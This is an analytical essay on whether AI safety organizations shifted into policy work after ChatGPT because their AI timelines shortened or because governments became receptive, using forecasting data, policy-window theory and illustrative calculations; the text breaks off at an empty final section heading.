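# Why AI Safety Organizations Moved into Policy after ChatGPT: Shorter Timelines or a Political Opening

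## What changed in AI safety after ChatGPT

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Part of the field works on catastrophic risks, such as AI systems escaping human control or helping a few people make a pathogen or shut down a country's power supply. For most of its history, that part was small and mostly technical. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, organizations working on these risks put far more money and people into policy, lobbying and public campaigning over the next three years. By one rough count, the non-technical workforce in AI safety grew from about 100 full-time posts in 2022 to about 500 in 2025, some of them in new government offices, while the technical workforce grew from about 300 to about 600.

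The timeline explanation is that AI safety organizations moved into policy because they came to expect very powerful AI sooner, and slow technical research no longer looked likely to finish in time. The opportunity explanation is that politicians and the public suddenly became willing to listen, so political work that had looked hopeless began to look worthwhile. Both could be true of the same organization, and they are hard to separate because ChatGPT surprised some researchers and also got the attention of ministers. Two later events reflect the political opening. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a public warning about extinction from AI, and in November 2023 the British government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

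### Who worries, and what they work on

The May 2023 warning, usually called the extinction statement, is a fair guide to who takes the danger seriously. In one sentence, its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable systems. Specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

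Signing such a sentence commits a person to little. It contains no mechanism, date or policy, and someone who saw a one percent chance of extinction, a century from now, could sign it sincerely. Other researchers have thought the worry premature. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, quoted the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky allowed that Ng might be right about some forms of advanced AI, but had found no systematic argument for the view.

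People who worry about AI risk have traditionally worked on technical alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It includes training methods, tests for deception or dangerous skills, efforts to interpret a model's internal computations and, more theoretically, the mathematics of idealized agents. AI governance is work on the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that shape how people build and use AI. For example, an alignment researcher might ask how to test whether a model is concealing something, while someone in governance would ask who should have to run that test, at what stage of development, and who may act on a bad result.

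Technical and policy work overlap. Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, announced a new team for "technical AI governance" at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. The team's tasks included looking for limitations in Responsible Scaling Policies, which are AI companies' own commitments to add safeguards as their models become more capable, and answering consultations by the European Union, the United Nations and the American standards agency NIST. A headcount could reasonably classify the team as either technical or policy staff, because it does technical work for a political audience.

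### The organizations

Six organizations recur in accounts of the move. Open Philanthropy was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety in this period. It advises Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who supply most of the money, on which grants to make. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) put its annual giving at more than $750 million, a total that includes grants for malaria, farm animals and housing. It has funded AI safety since 2015 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), after nearly all the events covered here.

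MIRI is the oldest of the six. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He gave up that assumption, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that published the extinction statement, combines research, field-building and advocacy. The Future of Life Institute dates from 2014, and its *About us* page lists more than twenty staff, most of them in policy, outreach and grantmaking. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a research institute with roots in Oxford that studies AI policy and trains people to work on it. 80,000 Hours, named for the length of a working life, advises people on careers that might do a great deal of good and has steered many of them towards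 AI safety.

GovAI already worked on governance before ChatGPT, and the Future of Life Institute was already involved in policy, so afterward they could only expand work they were already doing. MIRI, which had done little political work in roughly two decades, changed its main focus. It told supporters in its 2024 strategy update that policy and communications would probably rank above research from then on. An organization can grow merely because a donor offers it more money, but it needs a better reason to give up its main line of work, so MIRI's stated reasons deserve more attention than its size would suggest.

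### What "moving into policy" covers

"Moving into policy" covers at least five activities, which differ in their cost, the people they need and how much they depend on government officials being receptive.

Policy research is the kind of policy work closest to ordinary scholarship. Researchers work out how a licensing scheme for AI developers might operate, or how one country could verify that another had stopped a large training run. This work can begin years before an official asks for it, and arguably has to. But an organization can advise officials only if they want advice, however urgent it thinks its cause is. In late 2023, for example, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues invited sixteen people, including MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, to a forum on AI risk.

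Organizations usually place staff in government through fellowships, in which a charity or funder pays for someone with technical knowledge to spend about a year in a legislator's office or an agency. Much of the benefit comes later, as fellows take permanent jobs and are promoted. Lobbying, in the narrow sense, means asking legislators to support or oppose particular bills, and American tax law limits how much of it a charity may do. MIRI said that its charitable status limited its policy programs, and that it worked closely with organizations whose legal status left them freer to engage in advocacy. Lobbying may increase only some time after the decision to lobby, because someone has to set up a suitable organization first.

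Finally, public campaigning is aimed at voters and the press. The best-known early example from these organizations is Yudkowsky's March 2023 article for *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. According to Stewart, it was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week. Organizations can run such a campaign without a sympathetic minister, and may run it in order to gain one.

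An increase in one of these activities is therefore weak evidence about why another increased. Advisory meetings could surge entirely because governments wanted more of them, fellowships could surge because a funder had a ten-year plan, and a protest movement could grow even while government officials refused to engage.

### Transformative AI and timelines

Many funders and forecasters have in mind the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky gave the term this standard definition in 2016, along with a more detailed one that a technology can meet in any of three ways. First, AI systems could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, without human help and at a cost similar to that of human workers. Second, they could do everything human scientists do in developing some technology that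 then remakes society. Third, AI-based technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of an equally large change. The definition is looser than that of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) because it does not require a machine that can do everything a person can.

Readers tend to underestimate how large a change "transformative AI" refers to. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Luke Muehlhauser blamed this on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did with the Black Death or the two world wars. The definition is still imprecise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains the objection that it is far from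 obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to bring about change comparable to the industrial revolution. Forecasters can therefore disagree about when transformative AI will arrive because they define it differently.

A timeline is a person's or group's probability distribution over when such AI will arrive. People often summarize it by its median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. In autumn 2023, for example, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on when AGI would arrive. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. One answer of 52 years raised the mean but barely affected the median.

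People can also act on a probability of early arrival that the median doesn't show. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more, which is compatible with a median many decades away. He wrote that this belief was important to giving the cause as high a priority as Open Philanthropy then planned. If someone's median stays at 2050 while their probability of arrival by 2030 rises from 5 percent to 15, a chart of medians would show no change. But the risk they have to plan for this decade has tripled, and they might well change jobs because of it.

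### Policy windows and the Overton window

The opportunity explanation relies on two metaphors that people often confuse. "Policy window" comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 study of the US federal government. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarize his account as three streams that run more or less independently: problems that compete for attention, proposals that experts have developed, and politics. A policy window is a short period in which someone can join all three. Suppose a road bridge collapses and kills forty people. Engineers drafted an inspection law years ago, and a new transport minister wants an early success. For a few months, that law can pass. Without the draft, or with a minister who had promised to cut regulation, the collapse would probably not lead to a law.

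Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, compares the policy window to a space launch, which controllers abort unless every condition is right. Attention can rise and fall without any major change in policy, and a group that starts writing its proposal when the attention arrives has usually started too late. If Cairney is right, a burst of interest in AI should have favored organizations that had already done their policy research, which is a reason to do such research before interest rises.

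Kingdon compared people who push policy proposals to surfers waiting for a big wave. Cairney reports that later studies, especially of smaller countries and regional governments, found that such people can sometimes help make the wave. AI safety organizations may have done so, since Berger credited Open Philanthropy's grantees with contributing to both the British summit and the American executive order on AI in 2023. If they did help create the political opening, it was not simply an outside event to which they responded.

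The Overton window is the range of ideas that people can propose in public without others dismissing them as absurd. Joseph Overton, of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, used a narrower version. His colleague Lehman (2009) recalls that Overton ranked policies by how much government intervention they involved and marked off the band that a politician could safely support. Lehman thinks politicians seldom shift the band themselves and instead respond to changes in society that have already shifted it. The organizers of the extinction statement wanted such a change, and wrote in the post announcing it, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that they hoped the statement would bring the risk "further into the overton window".

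Schumer opened his forum by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", AI researchers' slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, while senators and their staff took notes. MIRI admitted that it would not have predicted such interest at the beginning of the year. A question that might once have embarrassed a senator had become a respectable way to start a meeting. But Schumer didn't need a bill, or the votes to pass one, to ask it, so the Overton window may widen without a policy window opening.

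### Why the answer matters

Political interest in AI safety fell after 2023. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Jess Whittlestone contrasts Bletchley with the early 2025 summit in Paris, which was nominally part of the same series. The organizers had replaced "Safety" in the title with "Action", and the US vice president, JD Vance, said there, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, says advocates can try to raise interest again, find policies that reduce AI risk while also serving governments' existing aims, or prepare plans for the next time interest rises.

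How an organization should respond to a hostile government depends on why it entered policy. An organization that left alignment research because it expected transformative AI within a few years, and thought the research was too slow, would have little reason to go back. A hostile government makes its policy work harder but doesn't give it more time. It also can't count on the next policy window, which may open too late. It has most reason to campaign in public, or to look for measures that an indifferent government would adopt for its own reasons, such as better defenses against cyberattacks.

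If an organization moved into policy because ministers had begun to ask for advice, its main reason for being there weakens when they stop asking. It can send some of its staff back to research and keep a few proposals up to date, since interest may well return. If a run of AI models disappointed, an organization that had moved into policy because it thought it had little time could return to slow research. One that had moved because officials were receptive would have no reason to leave as long as they were still willing to talk to it.

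## What each explanation predicts

Anton Leicht, who works on AI policy at the think tank KIRA, states the opportunity explanation most plainly in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024). He wrote that when ChatGPT caught politicians' attention in late 2022, organizations worried about the most advanced AI "saw a policy window opening" and put a lot of work into using it. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have changed their mind about how dangerous AI is or when it will arrive. An organization could have wanted AI laws for ten years but done technical research in the meantime because no minister would have met with it.

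In early 2025, Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* explained why access to politicians had been so easy to get. In 2023 politicians knew they didn't understand AI and urgently wanted someone to explain it. Few people could, and those who could were able to add their own warnings to the briefing. Leicht's main example is Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, whose meetings with prominent safety advocates led to the Bletchley summit and a government AI Safety Institute. If a few well-informed people can achieve that much without voters or a party behind them, an organization hardly needs a short timeline to justify sending someone to talk to politicians.

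One reader of MIRI's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* gave the reasoning behind the timeline explanation in a reply. The reader thought researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment in time, given how fast AI was improving, and concluded, "If we can't speed up alignment work, we have to slow down capabilities work." Capabilities work is research that makes AI systems more powerful, and slowing it across a whole industry probably takes a government. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether any government is interested, so someone who accepts it has reason to try politics even when success is unlikely.

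*Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (Akash, 2022) had made a similar argument on 5 November 2022, 25 days before ChatGPT appeared. Until a few months earlier, Akash and two co-authors had urged nearly every technical person they met to work on alignment. They now wanted 40 to 60 percent of alignment researchers to work on delaying AGI and making AI companies more cautious, up from the roughly 20 percent they thought were doing so. They assumed that AGI would probably arrive in 5 to 15 years and that alignment was very hard. Ministers' interest in ChatGPT can't explain a post that came before it. But Akash and the co-authors mostly had in mind persuading AI companies and machine-learning researchers, and they admitted that they had thought little about governments. They gave a timeline argument for leaving alignment research, but not one for lobbying.

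### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon's model helps explain why organizations might respond more to an opening than to the urgency of a problem. He developed it from the "garbage can" model, a 1972 theory of how organizations make decisions. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) quotes that theory's original description of organizations as collections of, among other things, "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". Kingdon wrote in his 1984 book that people often work on solutions out of self-interest, for example to keep a job or enlarge their unit, rather than because a problem has come up (passage reproduced on the University of Utah page *Garbage Can*).

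*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) describes the three streams. In the problem stream, an issue gains attention through statistics, feedback on existing programs, or a "focusing event" (something sudden and visible, such as a disaster). In the policy stream, specialists refine proposals, and those that seem feasible, affordable and compatible with prevailing values tend to survive. The political stream consists of the public mood, interest group activity and who holds office. The streams rarely join by themselves. DeLeo and colleagues describe the role of policy entrepreneurs, who spend much time and energy persuading officials that a proposal the entrepreneurs already favor addresses a current problem.

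Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, treat the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event. It was unusual for a focusing event because it involved a successful product rather than a disaster. They study how large technology companies have used their position to reshape AI policy, so the event that gave safety organizations an audience also gave one to companies with other aims.

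According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), many windows for major change open, but most close before anyone can use them. Since a proposal has to be ready beforehand, the opportunity explanation is consistent with some policy research, but not much lobbying, in years when nobody in government cares. A year of hearings could also have been an opening even if it produced no legislation. DeLeo and colleagues note that Kingdon designed the framework to explain which issues reach the political agenda, and that scholars only later extended it to whether governments adopt a policy.

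People also use the word "window" loosely, so a funder or campaigner who mentions one isn't necessarily giving the opportunity explanation. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or later accounts of the framework, but classed only 334 as applying it. Outside political science, the word can refer to a timeline. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that policymakers face "a closing window" for setting up safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it. In that sentence, the speed of the technology closes the window, whatever politicians want.

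### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the value of a policy campaign is *p* times *q*, where *p* is the probability that transformative AI arrives within ten years and *q* is the probability that the campaign succeeds. In this invented example, *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.01 before ChatGPT, so the campaign is worth 0.002. Afterwards, *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.05, so the campaign is worth 0.015, or 7.5 times as much.

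The rise in *p* multiplied the value by 1.5 and the rise in *q* multiplied it by 5. Taking natural logarithms turns these factors into amounts that can be added, about 0.4 for *p* and 1.6 for *q*. On this measure, shorter timelines account for about 20 percent of the rise and better political odds for about 80 percent.

Other ways of dividing the credit are just as reasonable. In absolute terms, the value rises by 0.013. If *p* rises first, while *q* is still 0.01, the change in *p* adds only 0.001, or 8 percent of the total. If *p* rises second, when *q* is already 0.05, the same change adds 0.005, or 38 percent. Because the factors multiply, a rise in one adds more when the other is higher, so we can say which one caused the increase only relative to a baseline.

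Organizations also have to choose between options, and a small change can alter their choice. Suppose an organization's present work is worth 0.012. Better political odds alone would raise the value of the campaign to 0.010, and shorter timelines alone would raise it to 0.003. Neither change would make the organization switch, but both together would. One director could then truthfully say that the organization moved because time was short, and another that it moved because ministers were listening. If its present work were worth only 0.008, the political opening alone would have been enough.

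An organization acts on its estimate of *q*, which may be wrong. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* (Seehrich and Schmidt, 2025) reports that the campaign group Control AI emailed British parliamentarians without an introduction, got 60 meetings and persuaded 20 of those it met to sign a statement on extinction risk. This surprised other people in AI safety. Politicians may already have been more approachable than advocates assumed, in which case part of the apparent political opening was advocates learning this.

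Advocates may also be able to raise *q*. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), the head of the French think tank CeSIA criticizes a prominent scenario for treating political will as fixed rather than as something campaigners could change. On this view, what matters is how much one more advocate would raise *q*, which could be a lot even when *q* is close to zero. The essay gives both reasons for acting now, since its author thinks that catastrophe may be only a few years off and that a new AI model has briefly caught policymakers' attention.

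### More policy work, or a larger share of it

In the example above, the value of the organization's present work stayed fixed. That is unrealistic if the work is also about AI risk, because a higher *p* raises the value of technical research too. Let *r* be the probability that a research project succeeds. Research is then worth *p* times *r* and policy is worth *p* times *q*, so the ratio of policy's value to research's is *q* divided by *r*, which does not depend on the timeline. If *p* goes from 0.2 to 0.3, both kinds of work become 50% more valuable, and an organization that preferred research should still prefer it.

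The simple timeline explanation can therefore account for growth in the whole field, but not for the change in the mix of technical and non-technical posts. By the earlier rough headcount, the non-technical share went from 25 to 45 percent between 2022 and 2025. If non-technical posts had only doubled, as technical ones did, there would have been 200 of them in 2025 instead of about 500. Greater urgency about AI in general might explain those 200, but the other 300 need another explanation.

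Shorter timelines might favor policy because research takes a long time, so its chance of success, *r*, falls as timelines shorten. Suppose a research program has a 2 percent chance of success if it has twenty years and a 0.5 percent chance if it has eight. If policy's chance of success, *q*, stays at 1 percent, policy goes from half as valuable as research to twice as valuable. Shorter timelines might also favor policy because it can delay dangerous AI. Seehrich and Schmidt write that governance and outreach "could buy us time to figure out technical alignment", in which case policy work would help researchers.

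Linch, a reader who replied to Akash, doubted that buying time was efficient. Linch estimated that perhaps 300 people worked on alignment research and perhaps 30,000 on advancing AI capabilities. One more person adds a three-hundredth to alignment research but, on a naive view, can offset only a thirty-thousandth of capabilities work, so they would have to be a hundred times better at buying time than at alignment research to justify the switch. This is a strong objection to persuading AI researchers one by one. It is weaker against legislation because a single law can bind all 30,000 at once, although the calculation must then include the low probability of passing that law.

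Organizations could also have shifted toward policy for reasons that have little to do with either explanation. *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* argues that people outside the leading companies lack access to the most advanced models, which limits what they can contribute, and that much alignment research also makes AI more capable. Both problems would make independent technical research less valuable even if timelines and politics had stayed the same.

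Short timelines can also count against policy work, because legislation is slow. The head of CeSIA cites mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would make it harder to obtain the parts of a dangerous pathogen. Advocates have wanted it for years, it would cost relatively little and the American government's AI Action Plan mentioned it, yet in mid-2026 it still wasn't compulsory. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* considers a scenario in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027. In that scenario, transformative AI arrives without binding international agreements about it or major American government investment in AI safety research. Anyone who expects this should be skeptical of a five-year campaign for a treaty.

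If shorter timelines drove the move, organizations should have favored political work that could have an effect quickly, such as public campaigns, executive orders and pressure on companies. Fellowships take longer to have an effect, so they better suit organizations that expect longer timelines.

Leicht argues that whether AI safety advocates moved too early depends on whether they thought this was their only chance. If they did, they should arguably have pushed even harder for binding rules. If they expected other chances, they would have done better to build up institutions such as the AI Safety Institutes and preserve their credibility for the next one. Demands for immediate binding rules therefore fit short timelines somewhat better, although someone who merely expects politicians to lose interest also has a reason to hurry.

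### The effects of ChatGPT on both

Many of the moves into policy came after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, when it was affecting both forecasts and politics. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, the launch set off enormous investment by technology companies, which sped up AI progress, and made policymakers aware of possible harms. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) found that the British government changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis after the model releases of late 2022 and early 2023.

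ChatGPT may be a common cause, in the statistical sense, of both shorter timelines and a political opening. Suppose an organization hired its first lobbyist in June 2023. Its staff might have tried ChatGPT and concluded that advanced AI would arrive ten years sooner than they had thought, or a parliamentary committee might have tried it and asked them for advice. The hiring date is the same in both cases, so a chart that shows policy jobs rising after 2022 fits both explanations.

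The two factors may also have affected each other. A famous scientist who comes to expect powerful AI sooner may say so in public, and a minister who hears this may become more willing to listen to AI safety organizations. Shorter timelines would then have caused the move into policy through the political opening, even if the organization the minister invited had never changed its own forecast.

### Periods that could separate them

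A better test is to look for periods when either AI timelines or political opportunity changed without the other. The years since 2015 include examples of each changing alone and of both changing together. They don't include a period when neither changed, but we would learn little about either explanation from one.

| | Political interest rose | Political interest was low or falling |
|---|---|---|
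| **Timelines changed little** | **2015–2017.** Timeline explanation: little new policy work, with new money going mainly to research. Opportunity explanation: policy work grows with the attention and shrinks when it fades. | No clear period. |
| **Timelines shortened or stayed short** | **2023.** Both explanations: a rapid increase. Timeline explanation: campaigns even where officials are unreceptive. Opportunity explanation: work concentrated where officials ask for it. | **2020 to late 2022.** Timeline explanation: people and money start moving into policy before ChatGPT. Opportunity explanation: some preparatory research, but little lobbying or campaigning. **2024–2026.** Timeline explanation: policy work continues or grows, with more public pressure. Opportunity explanation: it shrinks, pauses or moves to friendlier governments. |

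The labels simplify, especially "political opening". Governments were already interested in AI before ChatGPT, but mostly in other aspects of it. Schiff analyzed 63 documents on AI strategy that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. They often mentioned ethics, but the events and statistics they cited were overwhelmingly about economic benefits and competition between countries. Schiff, who revised the paper in October 2022, thought the policy window for AI was "not yet closed". Here, "opening" means interest in catastrophic risk, which an official could lack while writing a national AI strategy.

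The 2023 cell can still help distinguish the two explanations, because political interest differed between countries while everyone could read the same forecasts. Leicht counted Britain among the more receptive governments and thought the French government had made interfering with AI safety efforts a priority. If the opportunity explanation is right, organizations should have gone to London sooner than to Paris. An organization worried mainly about short timelines would care more about where companies were building the most powerful systems, so it would favor the United States whatever the political mood there.

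The later years are harder to interpret because organizations take time to respond to political changes. An organization that signed a two-year grant in 2023 would still have lobbyists in 2025 even if it had lost all hope of influencing anyone. New hires, new grants and new groups that appeared after political conditions worsened are better evidence than the survival of old ones. Whether an organization expected another opening also matters, since keeping a small policy team through a bad period is sensible if the next opening may be only a year or two away.

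Political interest also did not fall everywhere after 2023. In early 2025, Leicht thought that governments were largely no longer receptive to AI safety, even though AI capabilities were still growing rapidly. The test needs this kind of divergence. But by mid-2026, according to the head of CeSIA, 40 sitting members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. In September 2026, Lehane announced that OpenAI now supported some California bills it had previously declined to endorse, citing the recent jump in AI capabilities. Forecasts and politics had started to move together again, so decisions from 2024 and 2025 should be more useful for distinguishing the two explanations than decisions from late 2026.

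## When forecasts of transformative AI shortened

People who followed AI forecasting closely mostly shortened their timelines in the spring and summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT. The typical machine-learning researcher did so later, between mid-2022 and October 2023. Staff at AI safety organizations seem to have been closer to the first group. Akash and two co-authors were already assuming timelines of 5 to 15 years in early November 2022. MIRI's researchers gave a median of 9 years in autumn 2023, when the median for machine-learning researchers was about 24.

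### Cotra's biological anchors

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted a draft report on when someone could afford to build transformative AI. On the podcast AXRP (2021), she defined the term as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain performs and used that to guess how large a transformative model would have to be. She then used scaling laws, which relate a model's size to the data it needs, to estimate the computation required to train it. That estimate depended heavily on how long the model has to work at a task before it gets feedback, since training on tasks that last hours takes far more computation than training on predicting the next word. She then projected when a developer could pay for the training run, given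 cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets. Her own median was about 2050, with a 15 percent chance by 2036. Epoch AI, a research group that compared published forecasts, listed the report's median as 2052.

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 to 35 percent. Most of her reasons came from rethinking the problem, though two years of steady progress also played a smaller part. She had pictured an AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, but she now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because faster research would soon produce the rest. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At the rate she assumed, a doubling every two and a half years, the correction equals about eight years of hardware progress.

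Cotra called these changes fairly gradual. She expected them mainly to make her sound more urgent when recruiting people to AI safety or policy. This somewhat supports the timeline explanation, because someone at the field's largest funder had shortened her timeline and connected it with recruiting for policy almost four months before ChatGPT. But she wasn't sure that moving within this range should change many decisions.

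Cotra's report was still too cautious. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, when the real figure was about 200 percent. Over five years, the first rate makes algorithms about 4 times as efficient and the second about 240 times.

### Metaculus, month by month

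Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts of future events, has two long-running questions about general AI. For the easier one, "weak AGI", a single system has to pass several tests, including the mathematics part of the SAT and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the harder one, a system must also pass as human in a two-hour conversation with someone trying to expose it as a machine, and assemble a model car from instructions.

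| When | Median date for "weak AGI" |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 |
| August 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| About March 2022 | October 2042 |
| 19 April 2022 | November 2032 |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 |
| 3 July 2022 | March 2029 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 |

Metaculus's median forecast moved 201 months earlier in the year to spring 2023, based on figures in The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Of that shift, 163 months (81 percent) had occurred by 3 July 2022, another 17 by 9 December, nine days after ChatGPT's release, and the last 21 after that. At most 19 percent of the shortening therefore came after ChatGPT's release. On 9 December, New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) checked whether the chatbot had moved the forecast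 and concluded, "If so, not by much."

The 81 percent figure depends on the starting point. Metaculus users had already forecast 2032 in August 2020, so part of the fall in April 2022 only reversed a drift toward later dates. Measured from that earlier low, only about half of the shortening came before July 2022. The change after ChatGPT also looks larger when measured as a proportional fall in the expected wait. The wait fell from about 20 years to under 7 between March and July 2022, then fell by nearly half, from about five years to under three, between December and the following spring.

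An earlier post on New Savanna (2022) relays the blogger Scott Alexander's guess that three announcements caused the April fall: DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions; PaLM, a Google language model; and Chinchilla, a DeepMind result on how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data. In May DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images and play Atari games. One Metaculus user moved their forecast from 2034 to 2026 in response. The question requires one system that handles both language and games, and the user had doubted that anyone would bother to build one until Gato appeared. That revision had more to do with the question's wording than with how soon AI would transform the world.

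The median for the harder question fell from mid-2057 to October 2031 during 2022. Epoch AI recorded it at 2039 at one point in between.

Samotsvety, a smaller group with a strong forecasting record, changed its forecasts less after ChatGPT. It had previously estimated a 32 percent chance of AGI within 20 years, and its new estimates in Samotsvety (2023), published that January, were only a little higher.

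### Machine-learning researchers

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In summer 2022 the median answer was 2060. It had fallen to 2047 by October 2023, when 2,778 researchers answered nearly identical questions for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

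The earlier of these surveys took place after DALL-E 2, PaLM, Chinchilla and Gato, yet its median was almost the same as in 2016. The results that shortened Metaculus forecasts by more than a decade had apparently barely changed the typical researcher's forecast. The 13-year shortening came in the next 15 months or so, when ChatGPT and the more capable GPT-4 were released. Two medians can't show which release mattered more, or whether something else caused the change. The sample also changed. AI Impacts drew on two publication venues in 2022 and six in 2023, and had about four times as many respondents in the second survey.

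Researchers' answers about particular tasks suggest that many of them weren't following the latest systems. In 2022 they didn't expect AI to be able to write simple Python code until around 2027. In 2023 they moved that date up to 2025, though AI could arguably already do it when they answered.

The superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, were further out still. In a 2022 tournament their median for AGI was 2081.

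Some insiders had for years expected AGI much sooner. The December New Savanna post quotes a February 2020 article by the journalist Karen Hao about an annual vote at OpenAI on when AGI would arrive. Half the staff thought it likely within 15 years, or by about 2035. Hao described the vote as mostly a bit of fun, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a company trying to build it. Still, some people in AI in 2020 worked among colleagues who expected AGI within 15 years, while most of the profession expected it to take at least twice as long.

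Polls of the general public in 2022 and 2023 mostly measured how worried people were about AI, which is a poor guide to when they expected transformative AI. ChatGPT was the first capable language model many people tried, so any change in their expectations probably came after its release.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton had long believed in the methods behind modern language models. In a 2018 lecture quoted by Fortune (2026), he said it worked "much better to have a system that has no linguistic knowledge whatsoever" built in, and to let it learn everything from text. In 2023, however, he shortened his estimate of how soon such systems might overtake people. When he left Google that May, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think this was 30 to 50 years away or even longer. Days later he estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

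Hinton gave two main reasons for changing his view. He had come to think that digital networks might learn better than brains do, partly because many copies of a network can learn different things and then share what they learn. He had also been struck that PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. Google, where he worked, had announced PaLM in April 2022, so at least part of what changed his mind was available to him well before ChatGPT, and a year before the public heard that his view had changed.

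Yoshua Bengio's account better supports the idea that ChatGPT shortened forecasts. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but in 2023 he too moved to a range of 5 to 20 years. He said ChatGPT had prompted him to think again. In March of that year, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

Neither man ran an AI safety organization when he changed his mind, so their new forecasts can't directly explain why those organizations hired lobbyists. Any effect probably came through politicians, who might well listen to two Turing Award winners even if they ignored forecasts on Metaculus.

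### Weaknesses of the forecasts

AI Impacts surveyed people who publish machine-learning research, few of whom could have moved a safety organization into policy. The survey is good evidence of the advice a government would have received by consulting the profession at large, but poor evidence of what the leaders of safety organizations believed. Metaculus users probably think more like those leaders, but they chose to take part, and the number forecasting on the weak AGI question grew from about 20 in early 2020 to 747 in 2023. Some of the change in the forecast may therefore come from new forecasters rather than from earlier ones changing their minds.

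Forecasts can depend more on how a question is worded than on anything that happened in 2022. In the same 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, rather than every task. The median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for tasks, although a machine that can do every task would seem able to do every job.

Survey forecasts also depend on the analyst's choices. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst must fit a curve to each set and decide how to combine the curves. That may be why Epoch AI gives 2059 for the 2022 survey when the usual figure is 2060. A one-year difference is harmless, but small movements in the forecasts are weak evidence that respondents' views have changed.

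Published forecasts can also lag behind private ones. Cotra admitted in 2022 that she had an incentive to update slowly, because a large change would make people doubt her earlier judgment. She also noticed pressure to shorten her timelines, since most of her friends believed in short ones and she had constantly heard for two years that hers were too long. If others at safety organizations had the same incentive to update slowly, they may have privately shortened their timelines even earlier than the published dates suggest. That would lengthen the gap between the change in belief and the rush into policy, making it harder to explain by shorter timelines.

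### Longer in 2025, shorter in 2026

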